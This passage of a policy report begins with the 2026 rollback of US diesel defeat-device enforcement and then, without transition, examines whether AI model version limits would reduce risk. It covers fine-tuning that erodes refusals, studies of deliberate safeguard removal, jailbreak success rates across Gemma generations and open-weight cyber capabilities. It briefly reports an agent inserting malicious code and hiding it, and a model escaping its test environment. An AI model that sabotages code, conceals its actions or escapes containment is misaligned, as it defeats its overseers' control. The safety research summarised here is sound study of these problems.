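The department adopted an argument from the appeal of Tracy Coiteux, a workshop owner convicted of tampering. Coiteux's lawyers argued that disabling diagnostic software could only be a civil violation, because the crime covers only monitoring devices that the law requires someone to maintain, and the law did not require anyone to maintain the software. EPA's career lawyers disagreed, writing in an internal memo that Congress had wanted vehicles to meet emission standards in everyday use as well as at the time of sale. The government dropped the case before the appeals court ruled on the question.

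Some prosecutions connected with defeat devices may still be possible under the new policy. VNF's *Important Legal and Policy Developments Continue to Reshape Compliance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes a Washington State case in which prosecutors planned to drop the Clean Air Act charges but keep the smuggling charges. It also notes that prosecutors in the Volkswagen case had used broader charges, such as fraud and false statements. Volkswagen paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion.

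### Repair guidance and pardons

On 2 February, EPA issued guidance confirming that the Act's exception for repairs lets owners of farm machines and other off-road diesel equipment temporarily override an emission control. The equipment manufacturer John Deere had asked for this confirmation in June 2025. In its announcement, EPA (2026) accused manufacturers of using the tampering ban as a reason to withhold repair tools, forcing farmers to take machines to authorised dealers. Some farmers chose older machines without modern emission controls because they could repair those themselves.

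In his 29 June memorandum on road vehicles, *Lowering the Cost of Living by Promoting the Freedom to Fix*, President Trump gave EPA 30 days to explain which emission repairs people may make to their own vehicles. He also told the agency to consider testing programmes other than California's, and asked it to "consider deprioritizing" civil cases against people who try in good faith to return their own vehicle to its original configuration. Successful repairs of this kind were already lawful, so this last request mainly helps people whose repairs fail.

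EPA (2026) responded on 1 July with a letter to manufacturers confirming that the repair exception also covers temporary overrides on road vehicles. EPA also reminded manufacturers of their duty to share repair information and stated that the letter had no legal force of its own. The same day, it accepted SEMA's testing programme as evidence that a part does not harm emissions. EPA stressed when announcing the guidance that the actions "do not change the law", and Arnold & Porter concluded that they added little to the 2020 tampering policy.

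On 3 July, Trump pardoned 11 people, nine of whom had faced charges over emission controls. He had announced some of the pardons as relief for people punished for "fixing their car" (Price, 2026, *'I AM SETTING THEM ALL FREE, RIGHT NOW!'*). But the nine also included people who sold defeat devices, such as Aaron Rudolf, whose company, Rudy's Performance Parts, had been in a $10 million legal dispute over distributing them (Garcia, *Trump Just Pardoned 9 Mechanics For Deleting Diesel Emission Systems*).

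### What is still illegal

The federal bans on tampering and defeat devices remain in force, including for private owners. In February 2026 VNF put the maximum civil penalty for parts companies and workshops at $5,911 per vehicle or defeat device. State tampering laws also still apply.

In 2025 SEMA warned its members that defeat devices were still illegal, publishing a fact sheet to counter claims that the administration's other environmental rollbacks had legalized them, as reported in Autobody News' *Emission Defeat Devices Remain Illegal Despite EV Mandate Rollbacks*. The warning makes commercial sense, since member companies that pay for emissions tests compete with sellers that do not. SEMA still welcomed the end of criminal cases in January 2026.

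In July 2026, EPA also proposed a technical change that could make noncompliance easier. Many diesel engines use a fluid that helps remove nitrogen oxides from the exhaust, and they lose power if the driver lets it run out. EPA proposed ending these power cuts, saying that drivers need protection from sudden shutdowns caused by the systems. In *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), NRDC and other environmental groups argue that this would encourage tampering and leave no effective check that drivers refill the tank. They calculate that if 2% of heavy road vehicles ran without the fluid, a share they assumed for the calculation, those vehicles would emit an extra 2.4 to 4.3 million tons of nitrogen oxides between 2027 and 2055.

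### Sellers, repairers and political will

Supporters of the initiative have a good case that pursuing sellers was practical. EPA found them through their records, obtained orders to stop sales and covered hundreds of thousands of violations without inspecting trucks one by one. This plausibly reduced the supply of defeat devices while EPA prioritized them, but the evidence does not show by how much, or whether other sellers took over the business.

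Critics argue that the rules made ordinary repairs harder. Reichley (2026), in *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel 'defeat devices' raise pollution concern*, reports that the changes alarmed public health advocates, while people in the industry said truckers and parts makers needed clearer and more workable rules. The complaint about repair tools is credible, since EPA accepts that the tampering ban caused confusion about what manufacturers could share. But EPA could fix this by improving access to tools and information, without ending criminal cases against people who sell delete tunes. The 2023 cases that EPA highlighted mainly concerned companies whose products defeated emission controls, and none involved owners trying to restore them.

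It is easier to show that enforcement depends on political will. EPA began the initiative and wrote its current tampering policy during Trump's first term. In his second term, the government dropped the criminal cases and pardoned people who had already been convicted, although Congress had not changed the ban on defeat devices.

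## Do safeguards and security fixes carry over to modified models?

The most familiar argument for a version limit comes from software security. People keep finding flaws in a program after its release, and the developer fixes them in updates that users can install. Once the developer stops supporting a version, the updates stop, but attackers can still look for flaws in it. A company that builds a product on an unsupported version therefore passes any unfixed flaws on to its customers. If the law allowed people to modify and redeploy only supported versions, every product would at least start from a version the developer was still fixing.

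For AI models, this patching argument holds only if the developer can repair the flaw, the repair reaches people who hold copies and derivatives, and it survives the modifier's own training. Some kinds of flaw meet all three conditions, but many do not.

### What a patch is for a model

An ordinary software patch replaces a few lines of code and leaves the rest of the program alone. A model's behaviour comes from billions of weights acting together, and developers can seldom identify the few responsible for a bad answer. Instead, they usually train the model further and publish a new set of weights, which may also change its behaviour in unintended ways.

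The developer can also leave the weights unchanged and add a filter, a separate program that checks users' requests or the model's answers. The provider of a hosted model can improve its filter at any time. The developer of an open-weight model can only offer a filter for download, and each holder decides whether to install it and keep it running.

An adapter is a smaller kind of weight patch, a file of extra weights that the holder loads on top of the original ones. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) describes one that strengthens a model's refusals. Han and Takahashi calculate it once from a public model with safety training. Anyone who holds a derivative of that model can then attach it without further training and remove it later. Han and Takahashi work at Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology and did not build the models they patched.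 Outsiders can therefore repair an open-weight model after its developer stops, whereas ordinary users of a closed program usually depend on its maker.

Finally, a fix may change only the software that loads and runs the model.

### Flaws in software and flaws in behaviour

Some flaws in AI products have little to do with what the model has learned. Weight files in some older formats can contain code that runs when someone opens them. The program that loads the weights and answers requests can have the same bugs as any other server software, and a serious bug could let an outsider read patients' records or take over the machine.

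These flaws do need patching, but the fix rarely depends on the model's version. A hospital can update its serving program and keep the same weights, or convert them to a file format that stores only numbers. The people who maintain the serving program often didn't train the model, so Google could stop supporting a version of Gemma while other developers kept fixing the software that runs it. A limit on model versions would forbid that arrangement but allow a hospital to run the newest Gemma on a serving program that no one had updated for two years, which is more dangerous. Updating the serving program can occasionally require a different model, because the new release may no longer accept the old model's design.

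Flaws in behaviour come from the weights. These include giving dangerous instructions, obeying a command hidden in a document, and inventing a drug dose. Updating the serving program does not fix them, and a newer version of the model may not help either. GPT-4o's excessive flattery, for example, arrived with an update.

Current models also misbehave while their developers still support them. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. In one case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and then to conceal its actions. MacCarthy adds that, according to cybersecurity researchers, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped its test environment. People can report such incidents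 to a developer that supports its model, but the developer may not know how to prevent them.

### How a fix reaches people who hold a model

When a provider replaces a hosted model to fix a flaw, every customer's next request can go to the new version. Customers do not have to install anything or even know about the flaw.

Each holder of a downloaded model has to learn that a fix exists, obtain it, test it and replace the old copy. *Beyond the Binary*, a Brussels think tank report by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), says that open-weight models come with "no undo button". The developer usually cannot warn holders because it does not know who they are.

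A public notice would reach some holders of derivative models, but they may not realise that it concerns their model. Chae and colleagues describe a "hidden heritage problem" among open-weight models. Developers often train one model on text generated by another, or on another's judgements of good and bad answers, and they rarely disclose this in a standard form. A company may therefore not know which older model its own model learned its refusals from. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, frequently in several countries. A fix to the original must pass through each stage, and one inactive modifier can hold it up for everyone further along.

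Hosting a model does not fully prevent others from removing its safeguards, since many providers let customers fine-tune hosted models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites experiments from 2024 in which researchers compromised the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own fine-tuning service for less than $0.20. Gomes concludes that restricting downloads does not fix the underlying weakness. The weakness does remain, but the provider of a hosted model can refuse a training job, monitor the resulting model or shut it down, which a publisher of weights cannot do.

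### Moving a modification to a new version

A modified model is a separate set of weights, so a company that fine-tuned Gemma to draft discharge letters would normally have to repeat the fine-tuning on a corrected Gemma and test the result to benefit from the correction.

The computing for this is often cheap, but the company also needs its original training data. If that data was patients' letters, the company may have agreed to delete them when the project ended.

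*Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem on phones. A phone can learn its owner's habits by training a personal adapter for the language model that comes with the operating system. Apple updated the model on its devices at least three times in roughly a year. According to its documentation, each adapter works with only one version of the model, so an owner's adapter may stop working when the model changes.

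Chen and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy on a task in which models predicted which tags each of 19 people would give to films. Two of the upgrades they tested were from Alibaba's Qwen3 to Qwen3.5, which has fewer layers and a vocabulary of about 248,000 word fragments instead of 152,000. The old adapters could not be loaded on the new model. Using the new model with a general film-tagging adapter instead lowered accuracy by 15.4 percentage points for the smaller model and 12.1 for the larger one.

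Another test, the closest to a security fix, used an update that changed only Qwen3's weights and kept its design and vocabulary. The old adapters loaded normally, but accuracy fell by 7.2 points, and the updated model got 23% of the previously correct answers wrong. A modification can therefore appear to work on a patched model while giving worse results.

Retraining on the owner's past choices solved the problem. After the two Qwen upgrades, the retrained adapters were slightly more accurate than the old ones. For phones that no longer have those choices, Chen and colleagues propose having the old personalised model label a set of examples, then training a new adapter to give the same answers. On film tags, the results came within 1.7 points of full retraining. On one phone, moving to the larger Qwen model took 38 minutes and used 20% of the battery. This method could weaken security fixes,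 because an adapter that learns to imitate the old model may also learn its mistakes.

Modifications transfer more easily between very similar versions of a model. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) tests a simple way to transfer them between Meta's Llama 3.0 and 3.1. The method subtracts the original model's weights from those of its fine-tuned derivative to isolate the changes made by fine-tuning, then adds those changes to the other version. The result often performed about as well as a model fine-tuned in the usual way. The method also works from newer to older versions, so someone whose job suits an older model can import a newer one's improvements without switching models.

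*Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) presents another way to transfer fine-tuning without retraining or extra data, but warns that people still need to monitor and validate the updated models. For a medical product, these checks could easily cost more than the computing. A version limit would impose that cost every time support for a version ended, even if the developer had found nothing wrong with it.

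### Harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards

If the company does move to the corrected Gemma, its own fine-tuning may undo part of the correction, even when it trains the model only on ordinary hospital letters.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took models that refused almost all harmful requests and fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples. Afterwards, some models complied with up to 85.7% of the harmful requests. Accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10%, so a company that tested only how well its model performed its intended task could miss the drop in refusals.

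The researchers think that the models still detected harmful requests. They read the signals inside one model layer by layer and found that its tendency to refuse still grew, but its tendency to comply grew earlier and became stronger. Most of the damage was in the final layers, which turn the model's internal signals into an answer. This would explain why a few safety examples could restore the refusals. Lighter forms of fine-tuning also reduced the damage, but less so with more training data.

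Published derivatives vary more. Han and Takahashi tested eight relatives of Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on whether they complied with harmful requests. On average, the relatives scored 4.9 points lower than the parent on a safety scale. One scored 14.2 points lower, and another scored 6.2 points higher. The average overstates the effect of ordinary fine-tuning because the sample includes deliberately unsafe models and the raw model from which Meta made the Instruct version. Without the raw model, the average drop is about 3.1 points. Four Qwen relatives showed no average loss of safety on this scale, though they refused more harmless requests.

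Several studies have tested medical models, which are closer to the hospital example. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compares two medical models with the Qwen3 models they came from. The average safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger one. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) measures clinical reliability, including how models handle contradictory information. A medically fine-tuned Qwen3-8B did worse than its parent on every safety-related measure.

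Medical fine-tuning does not always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that the UltraMedical models became safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe. Results for Google's MedGemma depended on model size. Modifiers can apparently preserve safeguards if they plan for it, but they cannot assume that medical training makes a model safe.

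The size of the effect also depends on how researchers measure it. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned models sometimes answered safety questions incoherently and that automated judges were unreliable on such answers. Changing the test or the judge could change the conclusion. An earlier Canadian government study, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), calls for several rounds of fine-tuning and testing because a single result may not be dependable. This would be expensive for a small company. A law that required a safety test would need to specify which test and how many runs.

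These findings weaken the assumption that a model derived from a supported parent is safe. *SafeTune* (2026), a set of tools for finding and repairing this kind of damage, notes that the loss of safety is in the modified model, so the developer who fine-tuned it is usually best placed to measure and repair it. For example, Google could support Gemma diligently and never learn that the discharge-letter model had stopped refusing dangerous requests.

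Modified models can be repaired without Google's help. Han and Takahashi's adapter raised the Llama group's safety score by about 8.5 points on average, to above the parent's score. It also improved safety on the Qwen models, but some variants made the models refuse more harmless requests or lose general ability. The main tests used models with only one to two billion weights, and Han and Takahashi do not claim that the adapter would withstand someone determined to defeat it. It is better suited to companies that want to repair accidental damage.

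### Safeguards against deliberate removal

People who have a model's weights can generally remove its safeguards. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, including five that other researchers had hardened. It scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 (most harmful), and counted only tampering that left the model with at least 90% of its original score on a test of general ability. After the most effective tampering, every model scored above 0.74. Most of these models had no more than 8 billion weights, but early tests on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results.

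Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences, and none withstood the full set of tests while keeping the model useful. One defence reduced the harm somewhat but also cut a model's score on the general test from about 0.45 to 0.18. Another lowered the harm score after benign fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but gave almost no protection against deliberate tampering. Such a defence could still be worthwhile for the many people who modify models without meaning harm.

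MacCarthy argues that governments should require safeguards on open-weight models even though people can remove them. MacCarthy points out that fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards on hosted models, and no one treats this as a reason to release those models without safeguards. The argument is persuasive for ordinary users, most of whom will run a model unmodified. But it gives little support to a version limit, because someone who wants to remove the safeguards can also remove them from a supported version.

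### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

A more durable approach is to prevent a model from learning dangerous information. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed certain biology texts from the training data. They used harmless but related knowledge as a stand-in for information about biological weapons. A program searched each document for listed terms, and in one version a second program judged whether the flagged documents were about the unwanted subject. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

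The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered or unfiltered data. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered ones on the unwanted subject and about as well on unrelated tests. Harmless fine-tuning did not restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid a safeguard added after training. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood.

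A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that someone supplies along with a question, for example through a search tool. Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general habits, such as refusing harmful requests or avoiding abusive language. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these habits don't require precise knowledge, while detailed scientific knowledge comes only from a small share of the training documents. Even for knowledge, the results depend on how developers filter the data. Casper and colleagues cite research in which one form of filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

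Later studies differ on how much protection filtering gives against a determined person. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing. They also trained their own models on proteins instead of text, leaving out viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, but about $80 of computing restored the lost ability even in the largest one.

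These estimates assume that the person already has suitable data and knows how to use it. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the main obstacle. They note that the biology dataset in their tests came from a collection that cost over $200,000 to make, and that dangerous material might be harder to assemble. No one has properly measured how hard suitable data is to get. Filtering could stop most amateurs if good data is hard to find, but it would offer very little protection once someone publishes a suitable dataset.

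Developers may be able to make filtering stronger. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual word fragments instead of whole documents, and suggests that putting the material back would be manageable for the developer but quite expensive for an attacker. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went further by periodically training models to do worse on the unwanted subject during their original training, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. In the largest model, with about one billion weights, undoing this took 20 times as much fine-tuning as undoing document filtering alone, while removing word fragments only doubled the amount. Even so, the fine-tuning needed was small, at about 0.01% of the text used to build the model.

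Developers have to apply these methods while building a model and cannot add them later with a patch. If an old version already contains the unwanted knowledge, its holders can add filters or train it to refuse, but both are easier to undo. A newer version built from filtered data may therefore be a better starting point for modification, and its advantage would survive harmless fine-tuning. This does not show that newer versions are usually safer, because a developer can support a model without having filtered its data.

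### A version limit or a duty to update?

The patching argument supports a version limit best when the flaw is in the weights, the developer has fixed it in a newer version, and holders of the old version cannot repair it adequately. Dangerous knowledge that a developer has filtered out of a later model comes closest to meeting these conditions. In that case, banning new derivatives of the old version would prevent some avoidable harm. But a regulator could name the defective version, as in a vehicle recall, and leave other unsupported versions alone.

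The argument about flaws in serving software supports only a duty to update that software. A company should install the fixes whether its model is new or old, and a rule about the model's version would not require it to.

A company that fine-tunes a model should have a duty to test the derivative's safeguards, such as refusals, and repair any damage, because its own training may have caused that damage. When the developer fixes a flaw in the parent model, the company should check whether its derivative has the same flaw. If it does, the company could move to the new version, attach an adapter, add a filter or withdraw the product. A filter might be enough if the company runs the model on its own computers, but it would protect less well if the company also published the weights, because others could switch it off.

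A version limit could miss some of these cases. If Google issued a corrected Gemma but supported the previous version for another year, the discharge-letter company could ignore the correction for that year without breaking the limit. The limit would also force another company to stop using its derivative of an unsupported version, even if the company had repaired and retested it. A duty to update would require the first company to apply the correction and allow the second to keep using its derivative.

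The end of support still matters under such a duty, because fewer people may look for flaws in the old version and its developer no longer has to answer reports or publish warnings. Large companies and research groups can take over some of this work because they have the weights, but a small modifier may lack the skill or money. The law could reasonably require anyone who still offers an unsupported version to show who is now receiving reports and making repairs. If no one is, that is a good reason to stop that person from offering the model to others. It is a much weaker reason to ban a researcher from altering the same model on a private computer, where an unrepaired flaw puts few other people at risk.

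## Are older models riskier to modify than newer ones?

Age affects the risk of modifying a model in two opposite ways. An older version may refuse fewer harmful requests, attackers have had longer to study it, and its developer stops fixing it once support ends. But a newer version is usually more capable, so a copy without safeguards can do more harm.

Whether a newer model is riskier to modify than an older one depends on who modifies it. A company that fine-tunes a model for hospitals wants the safeguards to work, so it benefits from a parent model that reliably refuses harmful requests. Someone who wants to misuse a model will remove the safeguards first, which Hossain and colleagues largely managed on every open-weight model they tested. For that person, a newer model's better refusals make little difference, and its greater capability helps.

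### Safeguards across four generations of Gemma

The most direct comparison of successive versions covers Google's Gemma. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) tested one model from each of four generations. Starting from 400 harmful requests in categories such as cybercrime and misinformation, a program searched for variations that would get past the model's refusals. It ran this search three times per model. Another language model judged the answers. An attack succeeded only if the model had not refused and its answer was harmful.

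| Model | Weights (billions) | Success rate after the search | Success rate of the original requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 7 | 21.3% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 19.0% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 33.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 31 | 12.3% | 4.6% |

The newest generation did best and the second newest did worst. A company that moved from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 in 2025 to comply with a version limit would probably have ended up with a model that was easier to misuse.

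How the generations compared also depended on the topic of the attack. Attacks about cybercrime succeeded 83% of the time on Gemma 3 and 2% of the time on Gemma 4. But attacks about misinformation succeeded 53% of the time on Gemma 4, the safest version overall, and 7% of the time on Gemma 1, the oldest.

Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 in all three runs, but three runs are too few to establish statistical significance. The judge was also fallible. A larger model reviewed 46 answers that the judge had labeled harmful and gave 34 of them the same label.

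Model size is a confound because each generation's model was larger than the last. A simple benefit from size might explain some of Gemma 4's improvement, but it cannot explain why Gemma 3 did worse than the smaller Gemma 2. Mitra suspects that Google disturbed the earlier safety training when it added image handling to Gemma 3. Google may also have changed its training data or methods, or a more capable model may have given the search more to exploit.

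Mitra also tried the attack prompts found for each generation on the other three, and only 1.4% to 7.9% of them produced harmful answers. This somewhat supports the worry about known flaws, since moving to a different generation defeats most existing attacks, though people can still search for new ones.

### Other model families

*How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tested models with 7 or 8 billion weights, which largely rules out size as an explanation for their differences. The first Qwen chat model responded safely to 79.0% of harmful requests that used known tricks for evading refusals, compared with 35.4% for Qwen2.5 and 75.6% for Qwen3. Qwen3's rate fell to 52.0% when it reasoned at length before answering, a far larger change than the difference between the first Qwen and Qwen3. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, scored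 highest at 86.5%. A model that refuses too readily would also score well on a test like this.

Evidence that newer models are safer comes mostly from comparisons of the large developers' recent releases. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models out of 100 on how well they resist attempts to trick them. Anthropic's Claude rose from 70.5 for version 3.5 to 98.5 for version 4.5, and OpenAI's score rose from 51.4 for GPT-4o to 90.2 for GPT-5. Four Qwen3.5 models, with 9 to 122 billion weights, all scored above 98, so size made little difference to their results. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on ten models, likewise found that more recent generations were significantly more resistant than earlier ones, although the most advanced attacks still succeeded more than half the time.

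Even the most heavily tested hosted models have not improved steadily. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that resistance improved markedly from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, but that the next minor release lost most of the gain. Newer models are therefore safer on average for people who modify them in good faith, but a higher version number does not guarantee an improvement.

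### Newer versions can do more harm

Capability rises much more regularly. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures general ability, not danger. The open-weight GLM models from the Chinese company Z.ai scored 141.4 in September 2025, 144.6 in December, 146.6 in February 2026 and 149.9 in April. This rise of 8.5 points in just over six months is about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

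Government testers have measured hacking ability more directly. Z.ai published the next model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June 2026, and Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, compared the two. In one test, the models had to write programs that exploit known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

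Another test simulated an attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and Kimi K3 reached step 17. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. No one was defending the simulated network, so these results overstate what the models could do against a well-protected company. The two models come from different developers, so the comparison shows how much capability a newer downloadable model can add but doesn't isolate the effect of age.

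Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests and appeared to resist manipulation better than other Chinese open-weight models, but never refused in ten tasks that involved building working exploits. Compared with its Chinese rivals, GLM-5.2 was therefore probably safer for an honest modifier to build on, but also more useful to a hacker.

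### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

How much harm an old model adds depends on what people could do without it. If someone can lawfully download and modify a more capable model, banning modification of the old one prevents little. An old model should therefore be compared with the best open-weight models, which are only months behind the best closed models, whose weights developers keep private.

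In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average gap in general capability between open-weight and closed models since January at four months. The gap in hacking ability seems somewhat longer. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. The two models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which uses a different set of hacking tests, gives a gap of six to seven months for October 2026, so it is unclear whether the gap is still narrowing.

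A gap of a few months can still be large in practice if closed models have just improved sharply. In the Chrome test, the strongest closed models gained full control of the target program in 20 of 41 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

Open-weight models trail closed ones by about six months, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay that is neutral about banning open-weight models. It argues that closed models can be used during that time to warn people about dangers and help them prepare. Defenders have already had that time for a model from 2024, and people who want to misuse AI can now download something much stronger. The case for delaying access is therefore strongest for the newest open-weight models, which a version limit would leave free to modify.

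*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of when developers should hold back weights, cautions that the gap between release dates is not the same as the time a particular person needs to find a substitute, or the time until an actual attack. Someone with one gaming computer, for example, cannot run the largest new models and might depend on an old small one. Even that person would probably not wait long for a substitute, since Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best AI performance within a year or less.

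An old model could still add harm if it contained dangerous knowledge that developers had filtered out of every newer open-weight model. The argument would also weaken if developers stopped publishing weights, because the last open-weight release would remain the strongest available as it aged.

### How long people keep using old versions

Many people still download old models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open-weight language models. As of 23 May 2026, the most downloaded model with 7 to 9 billion weights was a version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024. It had 152.4 million downloads. A Llama 2 model was still ninth in that size range, with 31.2 million.

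These are lifetime totals, so older models have had more time to accumulate downloads, and automated systems may download the same file many times. Counting downloads in a single year avoids the first problem. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) report more than 500 million downloads in 2025 for Llama 3.1 and 3.2, both from 2024. The exact number is doubtful, since Lambert and Brand, who filter out unexplained spikes in the earlier data, count only 476 million downloads for all Llama models up to March 2026.

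People also keep modifying old versions. Llama's share of new derivatives on Hugging Face fell from 44% in August 2024 to 11% in February 2026. But it stayed around 10% over the last year of that period, even though Meta released few models, so many of these derivatives were presumably based on versions that were already at least a year old. According to a later Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research, Qwen models have 151,448 derivatives, Google's have 82,506, and Llama has about a fifth as many as Qwen. The report doesn't break these counts down by version.

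Researchers also keep using older models. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers on language technology published since 2018. Open-weight models with 7 billion weights were the most common size, appearing in 12,198 papers, and the most used of these came from the Mistral and Llama 2 families. Among papers that used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 71.6% relied on at least one version that the provider has since marked for retirement.

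Other measures suggest that people abandon models quickly. Hugging Face (2026) reports that engagement with an open model usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosted models, Llama's recorded share of open-model use fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. These figures cover only each month's ten most used open models, so some people may still have been using Llama there.

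These findings are compatible if enthusiasts follow new releases while working products keep the model they were built on. theCUBE Research notes that only one model appeared among both the 25 most downloaded and the 25 most liked on Hugging Face in 2026. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) found that members of an online forum for people who run models on their own machines valued reliability and local control, which are both reasons to keep a version that works. A survey of how long companies keep a model in service would be the most useful evidence, but none seems to exist.

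### Few known incidents involve old models

There seem to be very few clear examples of harm from modified old models, though this much continued use should have produced some if they were especially dangerous to modify. In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues wrote that no one had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models of any age, but they warned against treating this as proof of safety. The Mythos 5 and Kimi K3 incidents that MacCarthy describes involved new models.

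The lack of examples is weak evidence. A company may never learn that its old model gave a patient dangerous advice, and people who investigate an incident may not know which version was involved. In Dong and colleagues' count, even researchers, who have good reason to be exact, gave the precise version in only 14% of mentions of closed models.

### Gemma under three support windows

A legislature could define support as a fixed period after release. Google has not promised such a period for Gemma, so the table below applies three hypothetical periods to the main generations as of 5 December 2026. It leaves out specialised models such as MedGemma.

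| Version | Released | Approximate age | 12-month window | 24-month window | 36-month window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | February 2024 | 33 months | Unlawful | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Gemma 2 | June 2024 | 29 months | Unlawful | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | 21 months | Unlawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Gemma 4 | April 2026 | 8 months | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |

The 12-month window allows only Gemma 4, which had the best safeguards in Mitra's test. The 24-month window also allows Gemma 3, which had the worst, but forbids the two older generations, which did better. The 36-month window forbids nothing until February 2027, when it would exclude Gemma 1.

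Short windows can also leave people with no lawful version of a model. Under a 12-month window, Gemma 3 would have expired in March 2026, but Google did not release Gemma 4 until 2 April. A legislature could avoid this by treating the newest version as supported until its successor appears. But if a developer stopped releasing models, its last version would then stay lawful forever.

The same 24-month window works better for Qwen. It would now exclude Qwen2.5, which came out in September 2024 and did badly in the test of small models, but would still allow Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, which both scored much better. However, it would also exclude the first Qwen, which did slightly better than Qwen3. The window would have expired for Llama 3.1 in July 2026, two months after Lambert and Brand found it to be the most downloaded model of its size.

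### Where age is a better guide

A model's age is a poor guide to its risk of deliberate misuse, because the most capable open-weight models are usually the newest. Age is a better guide to how well a model refuses harmful requests, but a regulator could test that directly.

Age predicts risk best when the risk comes from flaws in the software that runs a model. When developers publish a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw in copies that no one has updated, and AI has made this cheaper. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Serving software that has gone a year without updates is therefore a serious risk, whatever the age of the model it runs.

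A model's facts also become outdated as it ages. The weights of Gemma 2, for example, cannot contain a drug warning that a regulator issued in 2026. This matters if a product relies on the model's memory for medical advice, but much less if the company supplies current guidelines with each request or uses the model only to turn a doctor's notes into a letter. The training data's end date is a better measure than the release date or the end of support, since a new model can already be out of date when it is released.

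If a law required developers to make their models label text or images as AI-generated, models released before the law would often lack this feature, so a regulator could use release dates to decide which models to check first. The regulator would still need to check the output, because someone modifying a model can add a label to an old model's output or remove one from a new model's.

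## Which laws and licences already restrict modified AI models?

California and the European Union have passed laws that affect people who modify AI models. The UK government put a related criminal offence before Parliament in 2025, and many developers add restrictions through their licences. Most of these laws depend on what the modifier did, such as removing a label, using a lot of computing power or adapting the model for a harmful purpose. None of them limits modification to versions the developer still supports.

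| Rule | What triggers it | Does the version's age matter? |
|---|---|---|
| California AI Transparency Act | Missing labels in generated images, video or audio | No |
| EU AI Act, rules for models | The amount of computing a modification uses | Only for transitional deadlines |
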